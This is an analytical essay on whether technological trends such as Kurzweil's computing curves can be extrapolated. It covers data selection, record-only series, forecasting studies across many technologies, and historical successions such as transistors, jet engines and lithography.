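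Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking data points that fit his curves. Lanier offered his own series, which runs from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the Mars probes that NASA had recently lost. Extrapolating it suggests that space exploration will wind down. Lanier didn't believe this extrapolation either, but considered it essentially similar to Kurzweil's.

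Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculator from around 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. Nobody thinks so, but that shows only that computing improved enormously, not whether it improved steadily. For the decades before 1945, when Kurzweil's chart and Nordhaus's larger sample disagree badly, the answer depends on which machines one includes.

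The boundaries between paradigms determine the number of successes. With a uniform prior and a series chosen in advance, n successful handovers give a mean of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Kurzweil's four give 5/6. Nagy and colleagues have no separate stage for relays, which leaves three handovers and a mean of 4/5. Counting only the two handovers since the rapid growth of the 1940s began gives 3/4. In the other direction, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* treats graphics processors as a separate paradigm, although they are integrated circuits. Dividing the same history into ten stages would give nine handovers and a mean of 10/11.

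Kurzweil published a chart of major inventions arriving at ever shorter intervals. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) pointed out that the chart ended about thirty years before the present, and that its line, if extended to 2005, implied a major invention roughly every week. Kurzweil answered that nobody can validly extend a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and that he had meant only to show acceleration in the past. He is right that the line can't be extended into the future, because a logarithmic axis that counts back from the present has no room for future dates. But it does have room for the missing thirty years, which were already in the past in 2005.

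Such a chart can also look straight without any real acceleration. If people remember recent inventions better than old ones, the gaps between the inventions they list will be longer further back in time, so a list made in any century will seem to show invention speeding up towards the date it was made.

Analysts have similar freedom in how they divide a series into periods. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They estimated the date of a break from the data, which removes one human choice, but someone still has to decide how many breaks to allow.

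### An index for eight centuries of small arms

When no single measure gives a regular trend, an analyst can combine several into an index, but must then also choose the weights. *Progress of computing WP* (2023) mentions that, depending on the weights, the price of telecommunications services had fallen much further than the official index showed.

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, searched for a regular index quite openly. Working at the US Army Research Laboratory, they used data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. Muzzle energy, the energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, showed no clear trend over the centuries, and neither did range or rate of fire. They therefore defined

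index = k · V² · D^a · M^b · R^c,

where V is the projectile's speed, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass, R the rate of fire and k a constant. They fitted the exponents a, b and c together with the curve that the index was supposed to follow over time. In the version they preferred, the exponents are 2.35, 0.61 and 0.39, and the logarithm of the index grows with the square of the number of years since 1200. The fit is very good, with an R² of 0.955.

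But they tried five curves, and all fitted about equally well, with R² between 0.94 and 0.96, because the exponents adjusted to each curve. A Brown Bess musket of 1722 fired three shots a minute, and an assault rifle of 2008 can fire 700. That difference alone multiplies the index by 1.1 with an exponential curve, by 8 with the preferred curve, and by 150 with a steeper one. Kott and colleagues rejected the exponential partly because it made the rate of fire almost worthless, although armies had worked hard to increase it. This is sensible, but it means the index and the trend can't serve as independent checks on each other.

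The dates matter here too, because the preferred curve rises again when extended back before 1200. It would put the weapons of the year 350 level with those of 2050.

The index is best understood as a measure of how modern a weapon looks. The fitting procedure picks the combination of features that rises most regularly with the date, so it will probably find a regular rise in any technology whose features have drifted in a consistent direction. Such a rise isn't evidence that weapons became more effective at a regular rate. Kott and colleagues leave open whether their index measures performance, and warn that raising it doesn't by itself make a better weapon. The index also didn't rise smoothly through every handover. By their formula, a hand-held gun of 1350 scores about a sixth as much as a longbow of 1180.

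The index can legitimately summarise the history and make forecasts that later weapons can contradict. Kott and colleagues imitated forecasters in 1800 and 1900 by fitting the exponents only to earlier weapons. The average error for the preferred curve was 11 per cent. This figure seems to refer to the logarithm of the index. If so, an error of that size for a modern rifle, whose index has a logarithm of about 6, would put the index itself off by a factor of four or five. The imitation is also imperfect, since a forecaster in 1800 would not have had a curve with a bend in 1832 to choose from.

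Now that the formula is in print, weapons designed after 2019 can test it properly. It implies that by 2050 the index will reach about six times the value for the best weapon in the data. Kott and colleagues added up the improvements that engineers were already working on and got almost exactly that increase. But they had to assume how much effective range would grow, and chose 70 per cent from a plausible span of 50 to 100 per cent. Across that span, the estimated increase in the index varies from 4.5-fold to ninefold.

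### Series made only of records

Kott and colleagues included ordinary weapons as well as outstanding ones, but many studies of technology keep only record-breaking data points. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) defines long-term improvement as the trend in those points, and Koh and Magee used the same rule for the information technology series. Nagy and colleagues defend the rule as practical, since the best devices are easier to follow than all devices when data are incomplete. Using only records is also a natural way to trace an envelope.

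But a series of records can never fall, and it can rise even when nothing is improving. Krug reviews the mathematics in *Records in a changing world*. If the distribution of attempts doesn't change, as in Kortum's model, the nth attempt is a record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records after n attempts is about ln n + 0.577, or 7.5 for a thousand attempts and 14 for a million. If the number of attempts grows by a factor a in each period, the chance of a new record in a period settles at (a − 1)/a. So if manufacturers doubled the number of models they brought out each decade, a new record would be set in half of all decades, even though the typical model never got better.

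Krug found that when the number of attempts per year stays constant, the second-latest record falls, on average, about halfway between the first attempt and the latest record. But the expected wait for the next record is infinite, so the orderly look of past records gives no useful date for the next advance.

Luck of this kind can't explain most technology trends. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared 171 series of records from sport, games, biology and technology, and found that random draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of them. Technology improved fastest, and in cases such as supercomputers new records arrived at a steady pace.

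It is hard to tell from records alone why the best result improved. Typical performance may have risen, or the spread between good and bad attempts may have widened, and the two can produce very similar records. Telling them apart requires data on the attempts that set no record, which a series of records leaves out. Berdahl and colleagues also concluded, from a study of elite marathon running, that records alone can hide much of the underlying process.

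For the question of succession, the greatest danger is that a series containing only record performances can hide a stall. Suppose performance doubles every year from 1980 to 2000 and then doesn't improve through 2010. The series has no points after 2000, so in 2010 the fitted line still shows a doubling every year and fits perfectly. If the analyst instead enters the best performance available in each year, the series has ten flat points, which are easy to see on the chart and lengthen the fitted doubling time to about 16 months.

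Errors in the data cause a further bias. Overstating a machine's performance may add a false record to the series and exclude genuine ones until another machine exceeds the overstated figure, whereas understating it usually just removes the machine from the series.

### The case for computation per dollar

Some of these objections apply less to computing than to other series. People might well choose to measure computation per dollar without knowing its history, because most buyers care about what a computer can do for the money. Kott and colleagues fitted weights to dates, which no one had to do for computation per dollar. Moravec and Kurzweil were interested in when machines might match the human brain, which is a reason to study computation whether or not its trend was smooth.

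The trend also doesn't depend on Kurzweil's own selection of recent machines. Rieber could not find the sources for Kurzweil's later data, and instead extended Koh and Magee's series with figures from hardware websites. In the extended series, instructions per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation, were still growing exponentially, even though processor clock speeds had stopped doing so in 2004.

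Moravec and Kurzweil had also published their extrapolations, in 1988 and 2001, before these data existed. Nobody can select data points that do not yet exist, so this kind of evidence deserves much more weight than another chart of the past. But the leading computers of 1988 used integrated circuits, and so did those that followed, so the later data test whether growth continued within a paradigm. They add no fifth handover to the four Kurzweil had already counted.

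### Designing a fair test

A fair test of the general law would start with a list of functions drawn up without looking at their trends. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* uses patent data to cover technology as a whole, and a patent classification could provide such a list. Researchers would group the technologies that do the same job and then draw, say, a hundred functions at random. Using an existing database of performance curves would be less work, but it may leave out failures. The sample has to exclude computing, because computing suggested the hypothesis.

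People who have not seen the data should then choose one measure for each function and write down how to handle prices and conflicting sources. The rule for conflicting sources matters in practice. In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, Grace (2017) found conflicting numbers everywhere when she tried to check whether computing hardware was still getting cheaper at its usual rate. The series should give the best performance available in every year, including years without a record.

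The rules also need numerical thresholds. For example, a component technology might count as stalled when its average rate of improvement over ten years falls below a quarter of its earlier rate. A successor would have to rely on a different physical principle, and it would be on time if the envelope regained at least half its earlier rate of improvement within ten years of the stall. These thresholds are arbitrary, so researchers should check whether others give similar results, but they have to set the thresholds before they start counting.

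A test should look for stalls in the leading component technology, not in the aggregate trend. A successor that arrives early keeps the aggregate trend from stalling, as transistors may have done, so a test based on aggregate stalls would leave out the law's best successes. Cases in which a rival displaces a technology that is still improving quickly should be counted separately, because nobody knows whether the rival would have arrived in time if the old technology had stalled.

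Some stalls will be too recent to judge, and researchers should treat these as unfinished rather than as failures. They should also record whether demand had disappeared or performance had reached a physical limit, as it nearly has for lamps. Defenders of the law could reasonably exclude cases of either kind if they say so beforehand.

If 30 out of 40 stalls had a timely successor, a uniform prior would give p a mean of 31/42, or 0.74, with a 95 per cent range from about 0.6 to 0.86. This estimate is lower than the 5/6 from four handovers, but much more certain. The range would be wider if many of the successes had a common cause. For example, semiconductors replaced older devices in computing, lighting and radio, and counting each as a separate success would overstate the evidence.

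Researchers can also follow a series forwards. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) describes how he began tracking the prices of computer components to check a claim that performance doubled every year or two. He kept collecting data until 2021, by which time the trends were slowing dramatically. To test succession, researchers would have to do the same for many functions and set a deadline for each successor before the current technology stalls. With ten-year deadlines, the first useful results would take well over a decade.

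## Data sets of many technologies

Nobody seems to have run such a test from start to finish, but several research groups have pooled data on dozens of technologies. Some studies find that technologies go years without improving and then improve suddenly, while others find exponential improvement steady enough to forecast. These findings are compatible, but neither is strong evidence about what happens when one technology replaces another.

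### Long waits and sudden steps

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis compared 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance mostly rose in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp gains. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times, while others never crossed. These findings contradicted the management literature of the time, which held that a new technology follows an S-curve that starts below the old technology's curve, crosses it once and ends above it.

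*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets. Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle, so carbon and tungsten filaments count as one technology and LEDs as another. They included every such technology in each market, so they could not pick only the cases that suited a theory.

One of their examples is the gas-discharge lamp, which passes a current through a gas. It stagnated for many years and lost the lead to the arc-discharge lamp, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. Someone applying a ten-year rule would have correctly recorded a stall and a timely successor, even though the stalled technology still had plenty of room to improve.

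Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model separately predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and the wait before it, during which performance stays flat. Both predictions draw on the technology's own history and on the typical steps and waits of the other technologies.

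The data cover 25 technologies and 804 technology-years in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, Sood and colleagues recorded the best performance of any product on sale. The estimated time between improvements varies widely. Magnetic storage improved by about 42 per cent every 15 months on average, and incandescent lamps by about 12 per cent every 20 years.

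To test the model, they held back the last five years of each series and forecast them from the earlier data. They tested an exponential, three S-curve models and a forecast of no change in the same way. Some versions also used explanatory data, such as the year a technology entered the market and its number of rivals. The table gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale. If these are natural logarithms, like the paper's growth rates, an error of 0.20 means missing by about 22 per cent, and 0.45 by about 57 per cent. The last column averages the errors the paper lists for each technology.

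| Forecast | Median error, no explanatory data | Median error, with explanatory data | Mean error, with explanatory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.24 | – | – |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Bass S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Without explanatory data, the exponential forecast did worse than a forecast of no change. This is a reason not to apply some version of Moore's law to any technology just because it is improving. But a five-year test favours a forecast of no change. If a technology improves by 10 per cent a year, that forecast is off by an average of 0.3 in natural logs over five years, but by 1.9 in the twentieth year, or nearly a factor of seven.

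Step And Wait clearly has the lowest median error, but its mean error is only slightly lower than those of the exponential and the logistic. It made no error on five technologies, almost certainly because they didn't improve during the test. Its largest errors were on technologies such as magneto-optical discs, laser printers and LEDs. Every model that used explanatory data missed the performance of LEDs by a factor of three or more on average. LEDs were about to take over lighting, so this forecast mattered most for succession.

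Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. They suggest that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. If so, each of Kurzweil's many candidates to replace Moore's law may progress more slowly than it would with fewer rivals. The data can't show whether rivals cause the slower progress, since firms may crowd into a market for reasons that also affect its rate of progress.

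A much larger data set shows the same unevenness in electronic components. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. It tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of each year's products reached, and counted an advance when that level rose more than about 26 per cent above its previous best. In 29 capabilities examined closely, 49 of 63 bursts of advance lasted a single year. A wider set of 204 capabilities had 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, an average of about one every nine years per capability.

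Components may still have improved in the years between advances. One that improved by 20 per cent every year would double in less than four years without any year counting as an advance. Once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall pace, the time since the last advance had no detectable effect on the chance of another. At least in these data, then, a long wait doesn't show that another advance is due or that a technology is finished. Adding twenty measures of the product market to four measures of past progress made their forecasts worse.

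### Steady trends in cost

Studies of cost have found more orderly patterns. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2012), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used data on 62 technologies to compare six formulas for falling costs. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data before a chosen past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

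The best forecasts came from Wright's law, which relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made:

c = aQ^(−w),

where c is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production, and a and w are constants. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. The near tie is easy to explain. If Q grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls at the constant rate wg, so the two laws give the same forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that production in their data did tend to grow exponentially.

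The laws give different forecasts when production stops growing. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by 20 per cent, so when production grows by 30 per cent a year, cost falls by about 8 per cent a year. If yearly output then levels off, cumulative production keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year, and after ten years cost is falling by only about 2 per cent a year. If Wright's law is right, a trend can fade because the market is full, even though the technology has not reached a physical limit.

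Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar collection of data but a different statistical model. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. In the usual trend-line model, cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and cost continues to fall from its new level.

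On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the trend line, especially over short periods. This result fits the earlier calculation for a late successor, in which growth returned to its old rate but performance stayed below the old trend line. It also gives reason to doubt forecasts that assume a technology will catch up with its historical trend after a poor decade.

If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

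K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks that build up over time, and the second from error in the estimated trend. If the trend is estimated from only five yearly changes, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, and the second is four times as large as the first at twenty years.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts, each using six years of data, with horizons of up to 20 years. The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. Forecasts based on more history were more accurate, as one would expect if the underlying rates were stable. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer series were long enough to test this.

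Their forecast for solar panels is very uncertain, even though the price per watt of capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. From the trend since 1980, they gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. With the same assumptions, the central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to $1.13.

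The model also implies how often a technology should end a decade no cheaper than it began. Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship. For a technology on that line, the chance is less than 1 per cent if its cost falls by an average of 10 per cent a year, and about 9 per cent if it falls by 2 per cent a year. These figures assume that the average rate never changes, so they cover stalls caused by chance but not those that occur because a technology has no room left to improve.

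Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some series contain clear structural breaks, where the trend changes, but conclude that these breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They don't count the breaks, though, and a break in one technology that hardly affects the average error over all 53 can still be disastrous for someone who depends on that technology.

### Steady rates in technological domains

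Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied broader groups of technologies, which they call domains. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* defines a domain by its function and the scientific knowledge it uses. Magee's group measured how performance changed over decades in 30 domains and found that each improved exponentially, at its own fairly constant rate.

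On this view, S-curves appear in data on individual components, companies and product generations, but not in long-run data on a whole domain. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites research on disk drives in which performance levelled off at particular firms while the industry as a whole kept improving.

The 30 measured domains cover less than 15 per cent of US patents. For the rest, Magee's group estimated rates from how central a domain's patents are in the network of patent citations. Their estimates for 1,757 domains range from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 per cent a year, for a kind of network-management software. At the slowest rate, performance takes about 37 years to double. The method gives each domain a single constant rate, so it can't detect a stall.

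### How steps can add up to a trend

The step-and-wait pattern and the steady exponential are partly the same process seen over different periods. If improvements arrive at random, with an average wait of w years, the chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10/w). For magnetic storage, where the average wait was 1.25 years, this chance is about 1 in 3,000, and a typical decade contains eight improvements. On a chart of several decades, the steps would look much like a smooth trend. For gas-discharge lamps, the average wait was 14 years, so about half of all decades would contain no improvement.

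Combining many parts makes a trend even smoother. A product's cost depends on many materials, components and factory processes, which usually improve at different times. If a hundred equally important parts improve in independent steps, their combined improvement fluctuates about a tenth as much, relative to its average, as the improvement in a single part.

The studies also measure different things. Kurzweil uses price-performance, while Sood and colleagues recorded only technical performance, such as a monitor's resolution or the light produced per watt. The best resolution on the market rises only when a firm launches a better monitor, but existing monitors can get cheaper in the meantime. Price-performance may therefore have improved rapidly during some of the flat periods.

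These differences also help explain why the studies reached different conclusions about the best way to forecast. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation, selected from 5,498 search results. They note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as best, since the choice depends on the data and the purpose of the forecast.

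Scale does not explain the whole difference, even if single technologies move in steps and whole functions improve smoothly, because most of Farmer and Lafond's series also follow one product, such as polystyrene or a type of memory chip. Magee's domains are wider but still narrower than a whole function. Each domain depends on a particular body of knowledge, so filament lamps and LEDs belong in different domains even though they do the same job.

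This limits how much the domain studies can support succession. They are good evidence that a trend can outlast individual components, firms and product generations. But Kurzweil's claim is about bigger changes, such as the one from vacuum tubes to transistors, and a trend within one domain involves no such change. Steady domains also raise a difficulty for his account, because if one technology can improve exponentially for decades without levelling off, it may produce a long trend without a successor.

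Sood and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, because they measured rival technologies in each market on the same scale. They found that technologies in the same market tend to have similar steps and waits. This is roughly what a lasting aggregate trend requires, since a successor that improved much more slowly than its predecessor would slow the trend. But the similarity is loose, as their model gives growth of about 1 per cent a year for incandescent lamps and 9 per cent for LEDs.

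They also report that newer technologies improved faster. This does not necessarily support Kurzweil's idea of acceleration, because the data cover the newer technologies mainly in their early stages, but the older ones in their middle and late stages as well. Even if all technologies followed the same S-curve, the newer ones would have higher average growth.

DNA sequencing is one of the few series in Farmer and Lafond's data that span a major change of method. Around the start of 2008, the large American sequencing centres switched from the Sanger method to machines that read millions of fragments at once. Their cost per human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to about $340,000 a year later. This was far faster than the earlier decline, so an extrapolation from 2007 would have been much too pessimistic. The case supports the claim that a new method can keep progress going,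 but not the stronger claim that the rate of progress stays steady.

### Technologies missing from the databases

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which researchers compiled mainly from whatever figures they could find in the literature. Removing near-duplicates left 66 technologies. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear power.

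This was a reasonable choice for a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but it used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone forecasting in 1970 might well have included American nuclear power among the improving technologies. Forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, but it does not appear in the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond found that removing a random half of the 53 remaining technologies made little difference, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual series. However, removing technologies at random can't show the effect of having left out failures.

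The remaining series are also a poor sample for counting stalls. Chemicals and metals account for 39 of the 53, and the chemical data come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The chemical series therefore end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of making many chemicals. Only 16 of the 53 series have 20 or more years of data, and only six have 30 or more. A 13-year series is too short to establish a trend and then show that it has stalled for a decade.

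Few abandoned technologies appear in the data. The list of 66 includes transistors and memory chips, but not vacuum tubes or magnetic-core memory, the devices they replaced. Black-and-white television is an exception, but its 22 years of data show only that its cost fell by about 7 per cent a year, with no sign that colour sets would replace it. Technologies that never reached the market, such as fusion power stations, have no selling price, so a database of costs can't include them.

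Sood and Tellis avoided part of this problem by including the losing technologies in each market. But they could choose only from existing markets, and for the 2012 study Sood and colleagues looked for markets with long histories and a wide variety of technologies. That requirement would exclude any function that a single technology has always supplied because nobody found a workable alternative. Succession has failed or never been tested in those functions, so a count based on the selected markets would make successors look more common than they are.

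M'Hamdi and Jeong also filtered out capabilities that had barely changed, dropping 185 of 907 candidates that failed to show a change of about 41 per cent over the available data. That is 20 per cent, the same share that Farmer and Lafond dropped, though this is probably a coincidence because the criteria were quite different. Together the figures show that lack of progress is fairly common even among technologies that people thought worth recording. They don't measure how often technologies stall, because a technology has to improve before it can stall, and some of these may have been flat from the start.

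Leaving failures out of a database can greatly change its base rates. Suppose 5 per cent of the technologies in a database stalled and never had a successor, and that such technologies were only a quarter as likely as others to be included. The true failure rate would then be about 17 per cent. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in the existing databases, so their success rates are better treated as upper limits than as estimates.

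Recent work still doesn't show how often an established trend breaks permanently, which is the figure that would help most. M'Hamdi and Jeong come closest, but they count advances and have no rule for distinguishing a long wait from a permanent stall. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) brings together a decade of work on time-series models of cost and performance. Those models can give sensible error margins for a trend that continues, but short series make it hard to estimate the chance that the trend will change.

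A research programme at INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, plans a public collection of data on technological change, hosted by Our World in Data. The collection will focus on the energy transition and on the performance and spread of AI. To be useful for measuring stalls, it would need to retain technologies that their makers have abandoned and record what, if anything, replaced them.

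## Single transitions: did the successor arrive on time?

Unlike cost databases, histories of individual technologies record what engineers believed before a transition, including the forecasts that turned out wrong. Transistors and jet engines arrived on time. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing chips, came more than a decade late, and a new kind of disk drive was also years late. Many engineers expected X-ray lithography and thin-film solar cells to take over, but neither did, because the older technologies kept improving.

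### The transistor and the jet engine

Bell Telephone Laboratories started looking for a replacement for vacuum tubes long before tubes had stopped improving. Mervin Kelly, its director of research from 1936, knew from telephone equipment that tubes burned out and used a lot of power, and that the relays that connected calls were slow and wore out. He encouraged a young physicist, William Shockley, to think about electronic switches. In December 1939 Shockley wrote in his notebook that a semiconductor amplifier was possible in principle, but the ones he and his colleague Walter Brattain tried to build didn't work.

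Wartime radar research taught physicists how to purify silicon and germanium, and in 1945 Kelly set up a group to study solids. The group's first design failed too. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material underneath from the electric field. While investigating this, he and Brattain built a different device, which amplified a signal in December 1947.

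Theory had shown that such a device was possible, but not when anyone would build it. Julius Lilienfeld had applied for a patent on a similar amplifier in 1925, and there is no record that he got one to work. Progress was quicker once the transistor existed. Hearing-aid makers were using it by 1953, because their customers would pay a lot for something small that saved batteries, and transistor computers appeared before tube computers had slowed down. Bell's telephone exchanges took longer. The first large electronic one opened in 1965 and still connected calls through metal contacts. The successor was on time for computing but rather late for telephone switching, the job Kelly had wanted it for.

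The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), used the jet engine to illustrate what he called a presumptive anomaly. This arises when engineers infer from science that an existing technology will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one would do much better, although the existing one still works well. Aerodynamic theory suggested in the 1920s that streamlined aeroplanes could fly far faster than those in service. Propellers would then become the problem. The tip of a propeller moves forwards and round at the same time, so its speed through the air is

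√(v² + (πnD)²),

where v is the aircraft's speed, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. If a three-metre propeller turns 25 times a second, its tips move at 315 metres per second when the aircraft flies at 755 km/h. That is 93 per cent of the speed of sound at sea level. At 900 km/h the tips go supersonic, and shock waves on the blades waste much of the engine's power.

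Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, got no money from the Air Ministry, and first ran an engine in 1937. In Germany, Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939. Ten months later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, unaware of that flight, concluded that gas turbines would be too heavy for aircraft. Britain and Germany both had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944.

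Later speed records support the engineers' reasoning. A German pilot flew a piston-engined aircraft at 755 km/h in April 1939, and fifty years later the record for such aircraft was 850 km/h, only 13 per cent higher. A British jet reached 975 km/h in 1945. But piston engines had not stalled before the jet arrived. Better parts, fuels and lubricants kept improving them until 1945, as Adner and Kapoor (2016) point out in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, drawing on Constant's history.

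In Constant's example, the inference turned out to be right. Chip engineers reasoned in much the same way in the 1970s and were wrong for decades.

### The limits of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. They shine light through a mask that carries the pattern and onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. With a lens in between, the smallest feature they can print is roughly

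R = k₁λ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the mask, the resist and the factory's skill. A wider lens prints finer features but has a smaller depth of focus, k₂λ/NA², so the wafer has to be flatter and in exactly the right place.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how experts derived a limit from these formulas in the late 1970s. They took k₁ to be 1 and k₂ to be 0.5. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, which means that

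k₂λ/NA² = 3k₁λ/NA, so NA = k₂/(3k₁) = 0.167.

The experts doubted that anyone could use optical wavelengths below about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a smallest feature of 1.4 micrometres.

Over the next decade, nearly every number in this calculation changed. Nikon and Canon entered the industry and built lenses with much higher apertures. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size, which raises the permitted aperture to 0.5 by the same algebra. Better masks and resists brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a different technology to take over within three or four years.

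According to Halfhill (2003), in *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009*, some critics predicted in 2001 that optical lithography would reach its limit at 65 nanometres. They were wrong again, and two years later every manufacturer working towards that size planned to print it optically.

The supposed successors used X-rays and electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths. Pease notes that researchers drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide with an electron beam in 1960, and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, and in 1982 a trade magazine called it "Optical's Heir".

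Both methods could print fine patterns, but not cheaply in large numbers. An electron beam draws a pattern bit by bit, which is slow. X-ray masks had to be the same size as the finished circuit, whereas later optical machines projected a reduced image from a mask five times larger, which was much easier to make. Electron beams also helped to keep optical lithography going. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, mask makers adopted them to produce more accurate optical masks.

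The formula for resolution is correct, as is the formula for a propeller's tip speed. But engineers can't change the speed of sound, whereas the aperture of 0.167 used in the resolution formula came from how factories worked in 1977. Henderson found that experts had used such assumptions for so long that they no longer noticed them. Anyone told that a technology is close to its physical limit could usefully ask which inputs to the calculation are constants of nature.

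### Thin-film solar cells

Most solar panels use slices of crystalline silicon about a fifth of a millimetre thick. Thin-film cells need a layer of semiconductor only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, which manufacturers deposit on glass or metal. In 2001 the Australian solar researcher Martin Green described a common belief, held since the industry's early days, that thin films would eventually replace silicon slices because they would cost less. He called thin films the second generation.

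For a few years this seemed right. Demand for panels exceeded the supply of purified silicon, whose price rose from about $30 a kilogram in 2003 to more than $400 in 2008. Thin-film makers used little or no purified silicon. At the end of 2008 the American company First Solar became the first to make panels for less than a dollar per watt, and in 2009 the market research firm iSuppli forecast that thin films would grow from 14 per cent of the market in 2008 to 31 per cent in 2013.

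Thin films' actual share in 2013 was about a tenth. High prices had led chemical companies to build many more silicon plants, and by the end of 2012 silicon cost less than $20 a kilogram. Panel makers also learned to cut thinner slices and waste less, so they used less than 3 grams of silicon per watt by the early 2020s, down from about 16 grams in 2004. Thin films then supplied only a few per cent of new panels. By the end of 2024, Chinese factories were selling silicon panels for around 10 cents a watt, already below Farmer and Lafond's central forecast for 2030.

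Thin-film solar panels became much cheaper, and First Solar still makes them profitably. But silicon panels were getting cheaper too, and people who expected thin films to win had assumed that the high price of silicon during a shortage would be permanent.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Optical lithography eventually got a successor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, one-fourteenth of the 193 nanometres chipmakers used before. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first images in 1986 to a sceptical audience. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that American reviewers rejected a related proposal the same year, arguing in part that nobody would ever need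 to print 0.1-micrometre features on silicon chips.

By the mid-1990s the industry expected to need a new method by 2005. An Intel-led consortium aimed to have a factory-ready EUV machine by 2004. Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at the Dutch equipment maker ASML in 1997, once predicted volume production in 2006. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, quotes him later admitting that he was 13 years out. In 2003 Intel was planning mass production for 2009, so production still seemed six years away, about as far off as it had seemed in the late 1990s. The first products containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

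Intel's rival IBM refused to name a date in 2003, for three reasons that later proved sound. Halfhill reports that IBM didn't know when the machines would be widely available, how soon suppliers could make enough flawless masks, or how long the older light would remain useful.

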